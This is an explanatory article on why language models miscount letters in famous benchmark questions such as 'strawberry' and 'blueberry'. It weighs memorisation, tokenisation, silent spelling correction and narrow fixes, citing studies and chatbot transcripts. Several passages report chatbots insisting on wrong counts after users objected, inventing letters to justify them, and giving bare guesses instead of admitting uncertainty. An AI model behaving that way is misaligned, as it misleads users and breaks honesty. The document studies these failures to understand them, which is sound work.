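# Benchmark Memes and Memorised Answers as Sources of Confident Error in Language Models

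## How language models store answers and read words

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, most of it from the web, including test questions that people shared because earlier models had failed them. The most famous asks how many r's there are in "strawberry" (three). In a Google developer forum thread titled *How many rs in strawberrry*, a user added an extra r to the word, making the right answer four, and tried the question on several models. One of them, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro, replied that there are three r's in "strawberry", which is correct for the usual spelling but not for the one the user typed.

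The model may have recited an answer from its training, but other explanations fit the same reply. Weighing them takes some background on how a model arrives at its answers and the form in which it receives words.

### Next-token prediction and repeated questions

Text reaches a model as tokens, units that are often pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes the probability that this token comes next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, write the probability of a complete reply as the product of these steps. For a question of $m$ tokens and a reply of $n$ tokens it comes to

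$$p(x_{m+1},\dots,x_{m+n}\mid x_1,\dots,x_m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_\theta(x_{m+t}\mid x_1,\dots,x_{m+t-1})$$

where $P_\theta$ is the learned distribution and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The formula has no term for truth and none for counting. If "3" is by far the most probable token after a question about r's, the reply will be "3", whether that probability came from something like a count or from many web pages on which "3" followed similar words.

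At each position in a training text, the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Training changes the parameters to lower the average penalty. If a question appears a hundred times and "three" follows it in 95 of them, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "three" a probability of 0.95. But the model doesn't store a separate answer for each question. It processes all text with the same parameters, and similar wordings tend to produce similar internal states and so similar predictions. This usually helps, because the model can handle phrasings that never occurred in training. But when a question differs from a famous one by a single letter, the model can still give the famous answer much of the probability it would have for the original question, unless training has made its predictions depend on that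 letter.

According to *FictionalQA* (2025), the most widely corroborated result in memorisation research is that repetition strengthens memorisation. The effect can be very uneven. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers tried to extract e-mail addresses known to be in the training data. They recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once, and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred fifty times or more, about one in four. The recovery rate barely changed up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply. The threshold may be different for riddles, but one would expect strong memorisation of a question that has been repeated across forums and news sites.

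Developers remove duplicates before training, and the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained without this step generated ten times as many memorised tokens. However, the step catches only exact copies and near-copies. People tend to retell a popular question in their own words, so many versions of it probably stay in the training data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that memorisation also grows with model size and with the amount of context in the prompt. A lightly altered question still supplies nearly all of the original context.

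Probability can also push a model into error when no famous question is involved. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 count the letters in a list. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the model was right 97% of the time when the true count was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. The proposed explanation is that the number 30 is more common in ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion, and it correctly answered 622.4. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the example still shows that a model can get a changed version of a familiar task wrong without giving the familiar answer.

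### Tokens and the letters inside them

Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that builds tokens from common character sequences. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that GPT-4's tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens, splits "strawberry" into str, aw and berry. Each token has an identification number, which the model converts into an embedding, a long list of values that it uses in its computations. The identification numbers don't indicate that str contains one r and berry contains two.

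So a model has to infer the spelling of its tokens from patterns in the training text, as *SubTokenTest* (2026) also points out. It has to do this many times for the same word, because a capital letter, a leading space or a bracket can change how the word is split. Rabe and colleagues count eleven tokens for "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary. Models partly succeed, and *Broken Tokens?* (2025) cites evidence that embeddings carry information about letters, especially in larger models. It also cites a plausible reason, which is that knowing the spelling helps a model relate forms of a word that have no token in common. For example, GPT-2's tokeniser keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries".

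Writing a word out letter by letter avoids much of the difficulty, because each letter then becomes its own token. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many D's are in DEEPSEEK, which the model receives as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps before its answer), spelled out the name, checked each letter and correctly answered 1.

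### Memorised answers, contamination and confident error

A benchmark meme is a test question that has spread so widely online that models' training data probably includes it and its answer. The memorised answer is the one a model has learned to associate with that question, whether or not it fits the question being asked. An altered item is a familiar question changed slightly so that the memorised answer is no longer correct. A model makes a recall error when it gives the memorised answer to an altered item.

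Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, usually worries researchers because it inflates scores. A model that has learned to associate "three" with "strawberry" passes the strawberry test whether or not it can count letters, so its right answer is poor evidence of ability. The same association can lower its score on "strawberrry", because "three" is correct only for the usual spelling. Neither effect implies the other. A model may get the famous question right only because of its training data and still answer the altered one correctly, for instance by spelling the word out.

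Outsiders nearly always have to rely on indirect evidence of contamination in commercial models because, as Barolo points out, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the detailed composition of their training data private. Comparing the date a question first spread with the date a model's training data ends offers a weak check. GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025, but according to Barolo its training data stopped at the end of September 2024. A question that first spread between those dates could not have entered through that data, though it could have entered through later rounds of training.

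A confident error is a wrong answer that a model states without expressing doubt, repeats across runs or defends when challenged. Kalai and colleagues trace the habit of guessing to the way developers and researchers score models. If a right answer earns one point and any other response earns zero, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. This explains bluffing under uncertainty well. In the DEEPSEEK example, each reply was a bare number, as the prompt had requested, and only a comparison of several runs revealed the uncertainty.

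A memorised answer can produce confidence in a different way. If training has put nearly all the probability on "three", the model has little uncertainty to express, and repeated runs will agree. Agreement between runs is therefore a poor guide to correctness on the questions that people have repeated most. Challenging the answer may not help either. In April 2026 the technology news site 9to5Google described chatbots that keep giving a wrong answer after the user has objected, using ChatGPT and "strawberry" as its example.

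### Four explanations for a wrong answer

According to the recall explanation, repetition makes the famous answer more probable, and the altered question is worded closely enough to the famous one to bring up that answer. If so, the model's wrong answer should be the famous one, not just a nearby number. The model should also fail more often on the altered question than on a matched control, an unfamiliar question of the same form and difficulty. Because the explanation doesn't depend on spelling, altered versions of famous riddles and pictures should produce the same failure.

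Reasoning models sometimes write text in which a remembered answer seems to conflict with a count. In a transcript printed in *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a model locates the r's in "strawberry" at the third, eighth and ninth letters, then writes that it remembers the word having two, and settles on three after several recounts. The transcript is at best weak evidence of a conflict inside the model, because the text a model writes may not match the computation behind it.

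Another possible explanation is that the model has no access to individual letters, and memory plays no part. Errors should then depend on the word and its tokens, regardless of whether the question is famous. Some evidence supports this. Xu and Ma tested nine models from 2024 on letter counts in 500 randomly chosen words, and accuracy ranged from 27% to 82%, although hardly any of those words can have been the subject of a famous question. *CharBench* (2025) found that models get worse at locating a letter as the token containing it gets longer. But in its simplest form, the explanation also predicts that a model should improve when it receives each letter as a separate token, and Xu and Ma found no such improvement when they tested this.

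To find out why models miscount letters, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained simple classifiers to read the letter count from a model's internal states. They report that the early and middle layers encode the correct count, but components in the last layers lower its probability. This suggests that the errors come less from a failure to represent the letters than from a failure to carry the count through to the output. They tested open models from 2024 with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on commercial models whose parameters are private. They also found that Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to most questions whatever the word, so a wrong number that a model keeps repeating may be its default answer rather than a well-known answer it has memorised.

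Silent spelling correction means the model treats a misspelt word as the standard word and answers about that word. Models have machinery that could do this. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models dictionary definitions with a stray character in an important word ("youneg" for "young") and asked which word the definition described. The largest Gemma 2 model still correctly answered 95% of the items it had always got right without the typo. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed models text as single characters and found that the models rebuilt the whole words in their internal states. When they deleted the rebuilt words, accuracy on ordinary questions fell.

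Neither team asked for letter counts, so it is still a conjecture that correcting typos leads models to miscount letters. A transcript in *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) comes close to this. A reasoning model asked to count the r's in "strawberrry" considers whether the user meant "strawberry", decides to take the word as typed and answers 4. A model that silently corrected the spelling would answer 3. If correction is the cause, models should also give the standard spelling's count for misspellings of words that aren't famous as counting questions, and they should have no trouble with correctly spelt words.

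For "strawberrry", then, recall and silent correction predict the same wrong answer, and a model that cannot use letters may give that answer by chance. Other questions can distinguish these explanations. The examples below show the answer expected under each explanation if it alone applied.

| Question | Correct answer | Recall | Inability to see letters (simplest form) | Silent spelling correction |
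|---|---|---|---|---|
| r's in "strawberrry" | 4 | 3 | Often wrong, with no tie to 3 | 3 |
| r's in "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-r-y" | 4 | 3, if the wording is still close enough | 4 | 3, if the model rebuilds the word |
| m's in "cinnammon" | 2 | No famous answer to give | Often wrong | 1 |
| r's in "refrigerator" | 4 | 3 only if the form of the question is enough | Often wrong | 4 |

The remaining explanation is that once a failure becomes famous, developers correct the model on that question without improving it on similar ones. Rabe and colleagues suspected this kind of narrow fix because in November 2025 the leading chatbots answered the plain strawberry question correctly, but versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still failed on small variations. They were deliberately looking for failures and show only a handful, so their examples can't be used to estimate an error rate. Testing for a narrow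 fix requires comparing the same system before and after the change. After a narrow fix, the model should get the famous question right but make as many errors on new words as before, whereas a real improvement in letter counting would reduce errors on both. A narrow fix can also introduce new errors. A model trained to answer "three" for "strawberry" may repeat that memorised answer when a user types an extra r, even though it previously had no such answer to recall.

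## The strawberry question and its altered versions

### "Two" in the summer of 2024

The strawberry question became famous because chatbots kept answering "two". A blog post of 10 August, *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), reproduces an exchange with ChatGPT that was going viral on Mastodon. ChatGPT counted two r's and, when the user asked whether it was sure, said yes. The user told it to count the r's in "straw" and "berry" separately. It found one and two, added them to get three, and then wrote that the combined word still had only two. The blogger tried the question and got the same first answer.

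Other chatbots did much the same. *Why can't AI models answer the question*, an article on the Philippine site Inquirer.net, quotes one that apologised for the confusion and then "respectfully" disagreed with the user who had corrected it. In *Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B is… questionably stupid + 1.5 is worse*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user Hat reported that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered two and the smaller Flash-8B answered zero, while the older Gemini 1.0 got it right. By late August the technology press was covering the question. TechCrunch (2024) attributed the error to tokens and warned that it would be hard to fix because the problem lay in the models' architecture.

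At the time, journalists were also reporting on an unreleased OpenAI system called Strawberry. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), quotes TechCrunch as saying that the memes and the reports were circulating together, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had taken the opportunity to show off the berries in his garden. In September OpenAI released the system as o1-preview, an early reasoning model. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes the code name as intentional, but TechCrunch noted only the overlap in time, so it is uncertain whether the question had anything to do with the name.

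According to the *Primer*, o1-preview correctly answered three, after about 22 seconds. Language Log's *The cosmic jam from whence it came* (2024) records that GPT-4o was still answering two on 26 September. When a user objected, the model placed one r after the t and the other near the end of the word. All of these models are long out of date, and their answers are now interesting mainly for what caused them.

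### Why models answered "two"

Models might have memorised the answer "two" from web pages about earlier failures, but an experiment by Rabe and colleagues suggests that the error can occur without this. They trained two models of about 0.9 billion parameters on the same text in the same order. The text came from SlimPajama, a cleaned version of an older collection, released in 2023. Rabe and colleagues date the first discussion of the strawberry question to around November 2023, and it went viral only in the summer of 2024, so SlimPajama can hardly contain more than a stray example. Based on the training ratio they give, the models were also trained on only about 16 billion of its 627 billion tokens. Asked to complete a sentence about the number of r's in "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2.

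This was a single prompt, which Rabe and colleagues call a vibe check. The same model answered only 12.6% of 2,450 other letter-counting questions correctly, so its failure on "strawberry" is unsurprising, as is its answer of 2. The experiment shows that a model can make the original error without exposure to the meme, but it is much weaker evidence about why large commercial models made it.

Xu and Ma tested the popular explanations on letter-counting tasks that their nine models had already attempted. GPT-4o had scored highest, at 82%, while the eight open models had ranged from 27% to 60.8%, with InternLM 2 the best of them. Rewording the question didn't help, whether Xu and Ma used their own paraphrases or a prompt that Anthropic's Claude had improved.

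Most people attributed the miscounts to tokenisation. Xu and Ma gave the models single-letter tokens, which didn't improve their counts. They also inserted dashes, spaces or commas between the letters and altered the words in ten other ways, such as swapping or repeating letters, but none of these alterations helped all the models.

Some researchers had instead suspected that models are trained on too little text written letter by letter to handle it. Xu and Ma gave models film reviews and tweets as strings of separate characters and asked them to classify the sentiment. Models that classified over 90% of ordinary reviews correctly lost only a little accuracy. A theoretical paper had also argued that a model's size limits how many distinct characters it can count. But when Xu and Ma varied the number of distinct letters in words of the same length, they found no clear effect on the accuracy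 of GPT-4o or Llama 3. Accuracy did fall once words grew longer than ten letters, the length of "strawberry".

Letting the models reason in steps before answering did help, and it brought GPT-4o close to 100%. So GPT-4o could count letters, but often failed to when it answered immediately.

Xu and Ma conclude that tokenisation does not cause the errors. Their experiment does not fully support this, because they changed the tokens only at test time.

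Settling the matter would require a model trained on single letters from the start, since one trained on ordinary tokens has had little practice counting letters presented separately. Rabe and colleagues' second model comes closer to such a test. Its embeddings included each token's spelling throughout training. It answered 3 for "strawberry" and got 27.4% of the other counting questions right, more than twice the ordinary model's share. At that rate it may have been lucky on "strawberry", but the gain on the larger set suggests that how words are represented during training affects how well a model counts.

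A model can spell out a word correctly and still miscount its letters. A transcript in *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) shows an unmodified open model that correctly writes out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, outputs that it sees one R, and then gives the total as 2.

Measurements inside open models suggest that small models hold some information about spelling but use it less than larger models do when a question calls for it. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When a word appeared in a sentence that asked nothing about its spelling, the classifiers could use the word's tokens alone to predict its first letter, last letter and most frequent letter (r, in the case of "strawberry") better than a baseline in all 16 models. When the prompt did ask about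 the letters, more information appeared in the later layers, at the point where the answer begins, and this increase was greater in larger models.

The same study gives a reason for caution about Datta and colleagues' finding that models represent the correct count and then suppress it. In Acharya and colleagues' tests, classifiers for letter counts beat a baseline that used clues such as word length only when the researchers chose examples in which those clues were useless. Datta and colleagues used different words for training and testing, so a classifier couldn't succeed by memorising words, but it could still learn that longer words tend to contain more of a given letter.

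None of this explains why so many models settled on two. In Datta and colleagues' study, the Gemma and Qwen models answered 1 by default, not 2, and the Llama models spread their answers about evenly over 1, 2 and 3. One conjecture is that models count a double letter once, which would fit GPT-4o's claim that there is one r after the t and one near the end. Another is that people had long written that "strawberry" has two r's when they meant the pair in "berry", as one might when telling someone how to spell it.

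### How "three" became the usual answer

Not every model learned the right answer as soon as the strawberry question became a meme. *The First Impression Problem* tested the January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 by making it skip its reasoning and answer immediately, 64 times per question. It answered 2 for "strawberry", although it reached 3 when it could reason. On a larger set of letter-counting questions in Chinese, it was right 99.2% of the time with reasoning and 55.8% without. By then many web pages discussed the strawberry question, but they quoted the wrong answer along with the right one, so training on them could have strengthened either.

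By November 2025 the leading chatbots answered the plain question correctly, and Rabe and colleagues had to vary it to get wrong answers from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. In their screenshots of 16 November, Gemini failed when they added an extra r to "strawberry" along with a parenthesis meant to confuse it. In another example, they asked how many r's were in a made-up word. Such a word has no standard spelling for the model to revert to and no well-known count to repeat, so this failure looks more like ordinary miscounting.

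In an appendix with screenshots from 7 January 2026, Rabe and colleagues claim that developers explicitly trained recent models on the strawberry question. Screenshots can suggest this but cannot prove it, because a model would give the same practised answer if the question appeared many times in the ordinary web text it was trained on. A commenter on Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* similarly guessed that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer because the publicity was embarrassing, but offered no evidence.

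Recent models did not all give the same answer either. Dataconomy (2025) reported in December that ChatGPT, running the new GPT-5.2, still counted two r's. The AI company Opper had published *AI Roundtable Poll · 11 models* by May 2026. Most models in that poll answered three, but Mistral Large and Qwen 3 Coder 480B answered two. In another Opper poll, online by July 2026, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answered three. Both polls are single runs on a company's website, so they don't provide error rates.

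Claude Fable 5 added that the question had become famous because some models answered 2. Unless it had looked this up, it must have learned it in training. The correct answer is weaker evidence that the model had seen the question before, because a model can work out the number of r's from the spelling. Claude Fable 5 also spelled the word out and located each r, so it may not have relied on a memorised "three".

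If developers did train models on letter counting, the benefit may have been limited. Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 to count letters in a variety of words, using examples with worked-out reasoning, and its accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy fell on two closely related tasks, from 74.6% to 64.4% for finding a word's length and from 57.8% to 35.0% for counting its distinct letters. Training on "strawberry" alone would presumably help with even less.

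### Adding and removing an r

The forum thread *How many rs in strawberrry* contains the best-known tests of a misspelt "strawberry". Judging by the model names, the tests date from February 2025 or later, and a closing reply mentions a version of Gemini from 6 May. Four Gemini 2.0 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all answered three for "strawberrry", which has four r's. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini listed all eleven letters and answered four.

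One user then suspected overfitting, that the model had learned the famous example too closely, and tried four spellings. The post doesn't name the model, which was wrong only on the spelling with one extra r. If the model had been recalling the famous answer or silently correcting the spelling, it would have answered "three" every time, so neither explains the whole pattern.

A model can also reach three without either. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* includes a transcript in which a small reasoning model repeatedly looks at the "rrr" near the end of "strawberrry", concludes that there are three r's, and only later adds the one in "straw". A model that stopped at the first step would answer three for "strawberrry" and, for the same reason, two for "strawberry". The table compares the forum replies with these predictions.

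| Word typed | Correct count | Model's reply | Recall or silent correction | Counting only the last group of r's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strawbery | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| strawberry | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| strawberrry | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| strawberrrry | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The model got "strawbery" right, although that spelling is also just one letter away from "strawberry". This is a problem for the recall explanation, even if the memorised answer takes over only when the question is close enough to the original. It is also a problem for the silent correction explanation, unless the model corrects an extra r more readily than a missing one.

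For "strawberrry", the unnamed model wrote that there are three r's in "strawberry", restoring the usual spelling, whereas it repeated the other two misspellings as typed. This looks like silent correction, but a model that had memorised the whole sentence "There are three r's in strawberry" would produce the same words. GPT-4o and two of the Gemini models kept the extra r in their replies and still answered three, so they had retained at least some information about the misspelling.

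Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gives the clearest sign in the thread of a model correcting the altered spelling. It listed the letters as s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, without the extra r, and then correctly counted three r's in that list. If its written steps reflect how it reached the answer, it made the mistake when spelling the word, before it began to count.

Like the typo experiments of Tsuji and colleagues, *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) shows that models can restore a standard spelling. When asked for the conventional forms of unconventional spellings, most models got every one right, but a user who asks about the letters in "strawberrry" has not asked for a correction.

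These results rest on one reply per spelling, and chatbots can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. A model with an even chance of getting each misspelt word right would get exactly two out of three right three-eighths of the time, with no special cause for the one it missed. The unnamed model's pattern could easily be due to chance.

According to the last reply in the thread, the May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro included improvements that should resolve the problem. Nobody in the thread reported testing the preview, and Rabe and colleagues' example with the parenthesis shows that some version of Gemini still failed on the extra r in November 2025.

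### Three e's in "strawberry"

Asking how many e's are in "strawberry", instead of how many r's, makes it easier to distinguish recall from silent correction of a misspelling. The correct answer is one. If a model answers three, spelling correction cannot explain the error, because the word is already spelt correctly. The model may have recalled the famous answer about r's.

The blogger smileplease (2026) reported this error in *how many e's are in strawberry?* on 4 May, days after OpenAI had announced, according to TechRadar, that ChatGPT could now pass the strawberry test. The blogger found the error by accident, typing "strawberry" by mistake while trying to reproduce a video in which chatbots miscounted the e's in "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three in several attempts and two in another. The blogger at first accepted "three" as correct, having forgotten that the question was about e's.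 ChatGPT identified itself as GPT-5.3 when asked, though chatbots are not a reliable source on their own version.

The blogger suspects that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to answer "three", and the repeated threes are consistent with recall. But ChatGPT also miscounted the four e's in "seventeen", so it may have been bad at counting e's in general and could have arrived at three for "strawberry" without the meme. The single "two" also fits ordinary miscounting better than a firmly memorised answer. Some of the prompts asked about both words together, so an answer about one may have influenced the other. Repeated runs in fresh conversations, with both "strawberry" and an unfamiliar word that has one e, would be much more informative than the screenshots.

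A similar test with the letter o, which doesn't occur in "strawberry", gives little support to the idea that models are recalling a memorised answer. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 6 models*, all six models eventually answered zero, but Sonar Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 first answered wrongly. When Sonar Pro corrected itself, it said it had wrongly placed an o after the w, which suggests that it invented a letter rather than recalling a memorised "three". The prompt gave 2 as a typical wrong answer, which may have encouraged the mistake. Models also make letter errors with other words. In June, Yank-Jacobs (2026) reported in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that Google's AI Overview, the automatic summary above its search results, still found p's in "Google".

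No one seems to have published a test of the leading models of autumn 2026 on the misspelt versions of "strawberry". Acharya and colleagues' study dates from November, but it covers only open models of up to 14 billion parameters and uses ordinary English words, so it cannot show whether the newest chatbots still miscount when the word has an extra r.

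## The blueberry question and GPT-5 in August 2025

By August 2025 most leading models answered the strawberry question correctly, and users were trying the same question with other words. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Keegan (2025) reports in *GPT-5* that Sam Altman compared the model to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". That evening the sociologist Kieran Healy asked ChatGPT how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry". ChatGPT answered three, but the correct answer is two.

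GPT-5 kept answering that "blueberry" has three b's through several challenges. Healy captioned his screenshots as if they were stages of a doctoral defence, from the outline of a thesis to a final attempt at rebuttal. He also remarked on how assured the replies sounded, with their "Yep", "Nope" and "Let's slow it down".

An article from the entertainment site Distractify, *ChatGP-5 Really Insists That There Are Three B's in the Word Blueberry* (2025), describes how ChatGPT defended that count. While spelling the word correctly, it placed the b's at positions 1, 5 and 7, although the seventh letter is an r. It also described a double b in the middle, which would put the last two b's at positions 5 and 6. These explanations contradict each other, so ChatGPT was probably not working from one consistent misspelling.

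Other users got the same wrong answer, including the blogger Meyer, who described it in *The GPT-5 Launch Was Concerning*. But one of Healy's students and the Distractify reporter got the right one. The reporter concluded that OpenAI seemed to have corrected the problem already, though a single correct reply is poor evidence of that.

### Woolf's repeated runs

Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir, tested the question much more systematically about a week after the launch. He chose ten models:

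- GPT-5 Chat, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI
- Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic
- Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google
- Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI

Woolf reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each run contained only the question. He left the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, at its default. He wanted the replies to resemble what an ordinary user would see.

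A second language model then read each reply and extracted the count. A text search would have missed too many replies, since a model may write "once" instead of "1", and some replies mention several numbers. Woolf found and corrected the second model's mistakes, which he put at about 0.5%. He published his code and the replies.

Woolf first asked each model 100 times how many r's are in "strawberry". Nine of the ten answered three every time. The tenth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes answered two and sometimes four. A model that gets all 100 right could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%.

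Woolf then asked each model 274 times how many b's are in "blueberry". Most were again right every time, but GPT-5 Chat was wrong often enough that he checked his raw data for a fault in his program. He found none, and he got the same poor results when he bypassed OpenRouter and queried OpenAI directly. He gives no percentage for the failures in his text. In the wrong replies he prints, GPT-5 Chat always answers three.

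Newer models have replaced all ten. No one seems to have published similar repeated runs on "blueberry" for the leading models of autumn 2026.

### Tokens and the faulty router

When Healy's post reached the forum Hacker News, many commenters blamed tokenisation. Woolf thinks that tokenisation makes counting harder but cannot explain this result on its own. He points out that Healy typed "blueberry" in several formats, including one that produces single-character tokens, and that ChatGPT still answered three. If language models could not count letters, all of them should have failed on "blueberry", but most did not. Woolf also found it hard to believe that a year of heavy spending on training had brought no progress on such a simple task.

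The argument from Healy's formatting is not very strong. ChatGPT had already answered "three" in the same conversation before Healy separated the letters, and that answer may have influenced the later ones. Separating the letters hadn't helped Xu and Ma's models either, so tokenisation could still be to blame.

The comparison between models is more convincing. All ten models received the word as tokens, though not necessarily the same ones, and most counted correctly. Something more specific than the use of tokens must explain why GPT-5 Chat did so much worse than the others, and why it failed on "blueberry" but never on "strawberry".

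ChatGPT's router, the software that chose which model answered a question, may partly explain the screenshots. In ChatGPT, "GPT-5" referred to several models. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's documentation listed fast versions, slower reasoning versions and a router that switched between them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* adds that smaller versions took over when a user reached a usage limit. In an 8 August post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman wrote that the router had been down for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. He also promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

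Healy's conversation took place on the day of the router fault, so his screenshots can't show which model answered him or whether a working router would have chosen another.

Woolf's runs don't have this problem, because he requested each model by name. GPT-5 Chat, which OpenAI also made available to developers, was the non-reasoning model used in ChatGPT. The router may explain why Healy's question went to a weaker model, but not why that model answered three. Even a working router might have sent such a short and apparently easy question to the fast model.

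### Whether "three" came from "strawberry"

The case for recall rests on the similarity of the questions. Woolf's two prompts were identical except for the letter and the fruit, and both fruits end in "berry". GPT-5 Chat answered three for "strawberry" in all 100 runs, and three was also its wrong answer for "blueberry". One would expect this pattern if training had taught the model to answer "three" whenever someone asked it to count a letter in the name of a berry.

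Woolf suggests a slightly different explanation. He thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably added the strawberry question to their training data, and that "blueberry" may be just different enough to make a model fail. Such a narrow fix would explain why a model gets "strawberry" right and "blueberry" wrong, but not why the wrong answer is three.

The matching number is weak evidence of recall. If ordinary miscounts are usually off by one, the likely wrong answers for a word with two b's are one and three. If recall always produces "three" and an ordinary miscount produces it half the time, seeing "three" only doubles the odds in favour of recall. Hundreds more runs on the same question don't raise the odds much further, because a model that miscounts this word may miscount it the same way every time.

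Recall also poorly explains some of the other models' errors. In its reasoning before answering, gpt-oss-20b called 1 the likely count and then claimed that "blueberry" contains one b. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "two" and "four" for "strawberry" itself, so it clearly had no fixed answer of "three" to the original question.

Gemini 2.5 Pro counted three b's in "blueberry", one at the start of the word and two in the middle, much like the double b that ChatGPT described to Healy. There are two possible explanations, both conjectures. Models may register that the word contains a double letter but attach the doubling to the b instead of the r, which would give three without any memory of "strawberry". Or they may have learned the usual explanation for "strawberry", one r in the first part and two in "berry", and applied it to the wrong letter, which would be a kind of recall.

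GPT-5 also made letter errors that had nothing to do with the number three. Keegan reproduces a post from the same evening in which a user asked GPT-5 for the US states with an r in their names, and its list included Indiana, Illinois and Texas. The model may simply be bad at tasks involving letters, though the router fault may have affected this reply too.

Woolf tested only the two berry names, so his experiment has no matched control. "Bluebird" would have been a good one because it also has b's in first and fifth place but is not a famous counting question. If GPT-5 Chat had answered three for "bluebird" as often as for "blueberry", there would be little reason to suspect that it was recalling the answer for "strawberry". Asking about the single l in "blueberry" would also have helped, because miscounting is less likely to produce "three" when the correct answer is one.

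### Invented letters and insistence

In the wrong replies that Woolf prints, GPT-5 Chat gives the number first and the evidence afterwards. Once the model has written that b appears three times, it is very likely to list three, whatever the word contains. One reply lists "b, b, b". Another gets its third b by changing the spelling to "blueberrby" and ends with a green check mark. A third places the extra b "before the final part" of the word.

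Many of GPT-5 Chat's correct replies began with the same mistake. In Woolf's example, the model first gave a count of three b's, correctly listed the first and fifth letters, and then wrote in the third entry that there was no b there. It then spelled out the word and changed its answer to two. Claude Sonnet 4 went through all nine letters before giving a number. Xu and Ma found that models count better when they reason first, which suggests that this order helps, although the two models differ in many other ways.

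A confident tone does not show that a model has firmly memorised its answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated in one reply that "strawberry" has two r's and in another that it has four, and put the number in bold both times. A user who saw only one reply would have had no hint that the answer varied.

A chatbot's insistence on an answer is also not evidence that it memorised the answer, because it generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. After several replies asserting that "blueberry" has three b's, it may be more likely to defend that count than to retract it, even if the first "three" was a miscount. Healy's long exchange is therefore a clear case of confident error but reveals little about where the answer came from. Woolf's runs are more useful for that question because each began without an earlier answer.

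### "Seventeen" in ChatGPT Voice

A similar exchange with ChatGPT Voice, which holds spoken conversations, went viral in September 2026. In a clip posted on 13 September, the content creator Husk asks how many e's are in "seventeen", which has four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes how ChatGPT spells the word aloud correctly and then says there are three. Husk objects several times, and ChatGPT repeats its answer. It eventually replies "Alright", but when Husk asks whether it now agrees, it says the number is still three.

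Viewers quoted in The Poke's *This hilarious video of ChatGPT’s struggle to spell ‘Seventeen’* (2026) pointed to a moment when ChatGPT, counting aloud, reaches three and then says "still three" for another e. The conversation therefore contained the correct spelling, and the error was in keeping count.

In the clip, ChatGPT claims to be running GPT-6. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee replied to Husk that ChatGPT Voice was still using an older model, GPT-Live-1. This model can pass a question to a more powerful one but had not done so here. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the voice model keeps the conversation going and delegates questions that need a web search or deeper reasoning. Husk asked why a user's objection didn't prompt the voice model to delegate, and the employee called this a good point.

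So the clip isn't evidence that GPT-6 miscounts letters. As with Healy's screenshots, the product's name didn't show which model had answered, and here the chatbot also misidentified the model.

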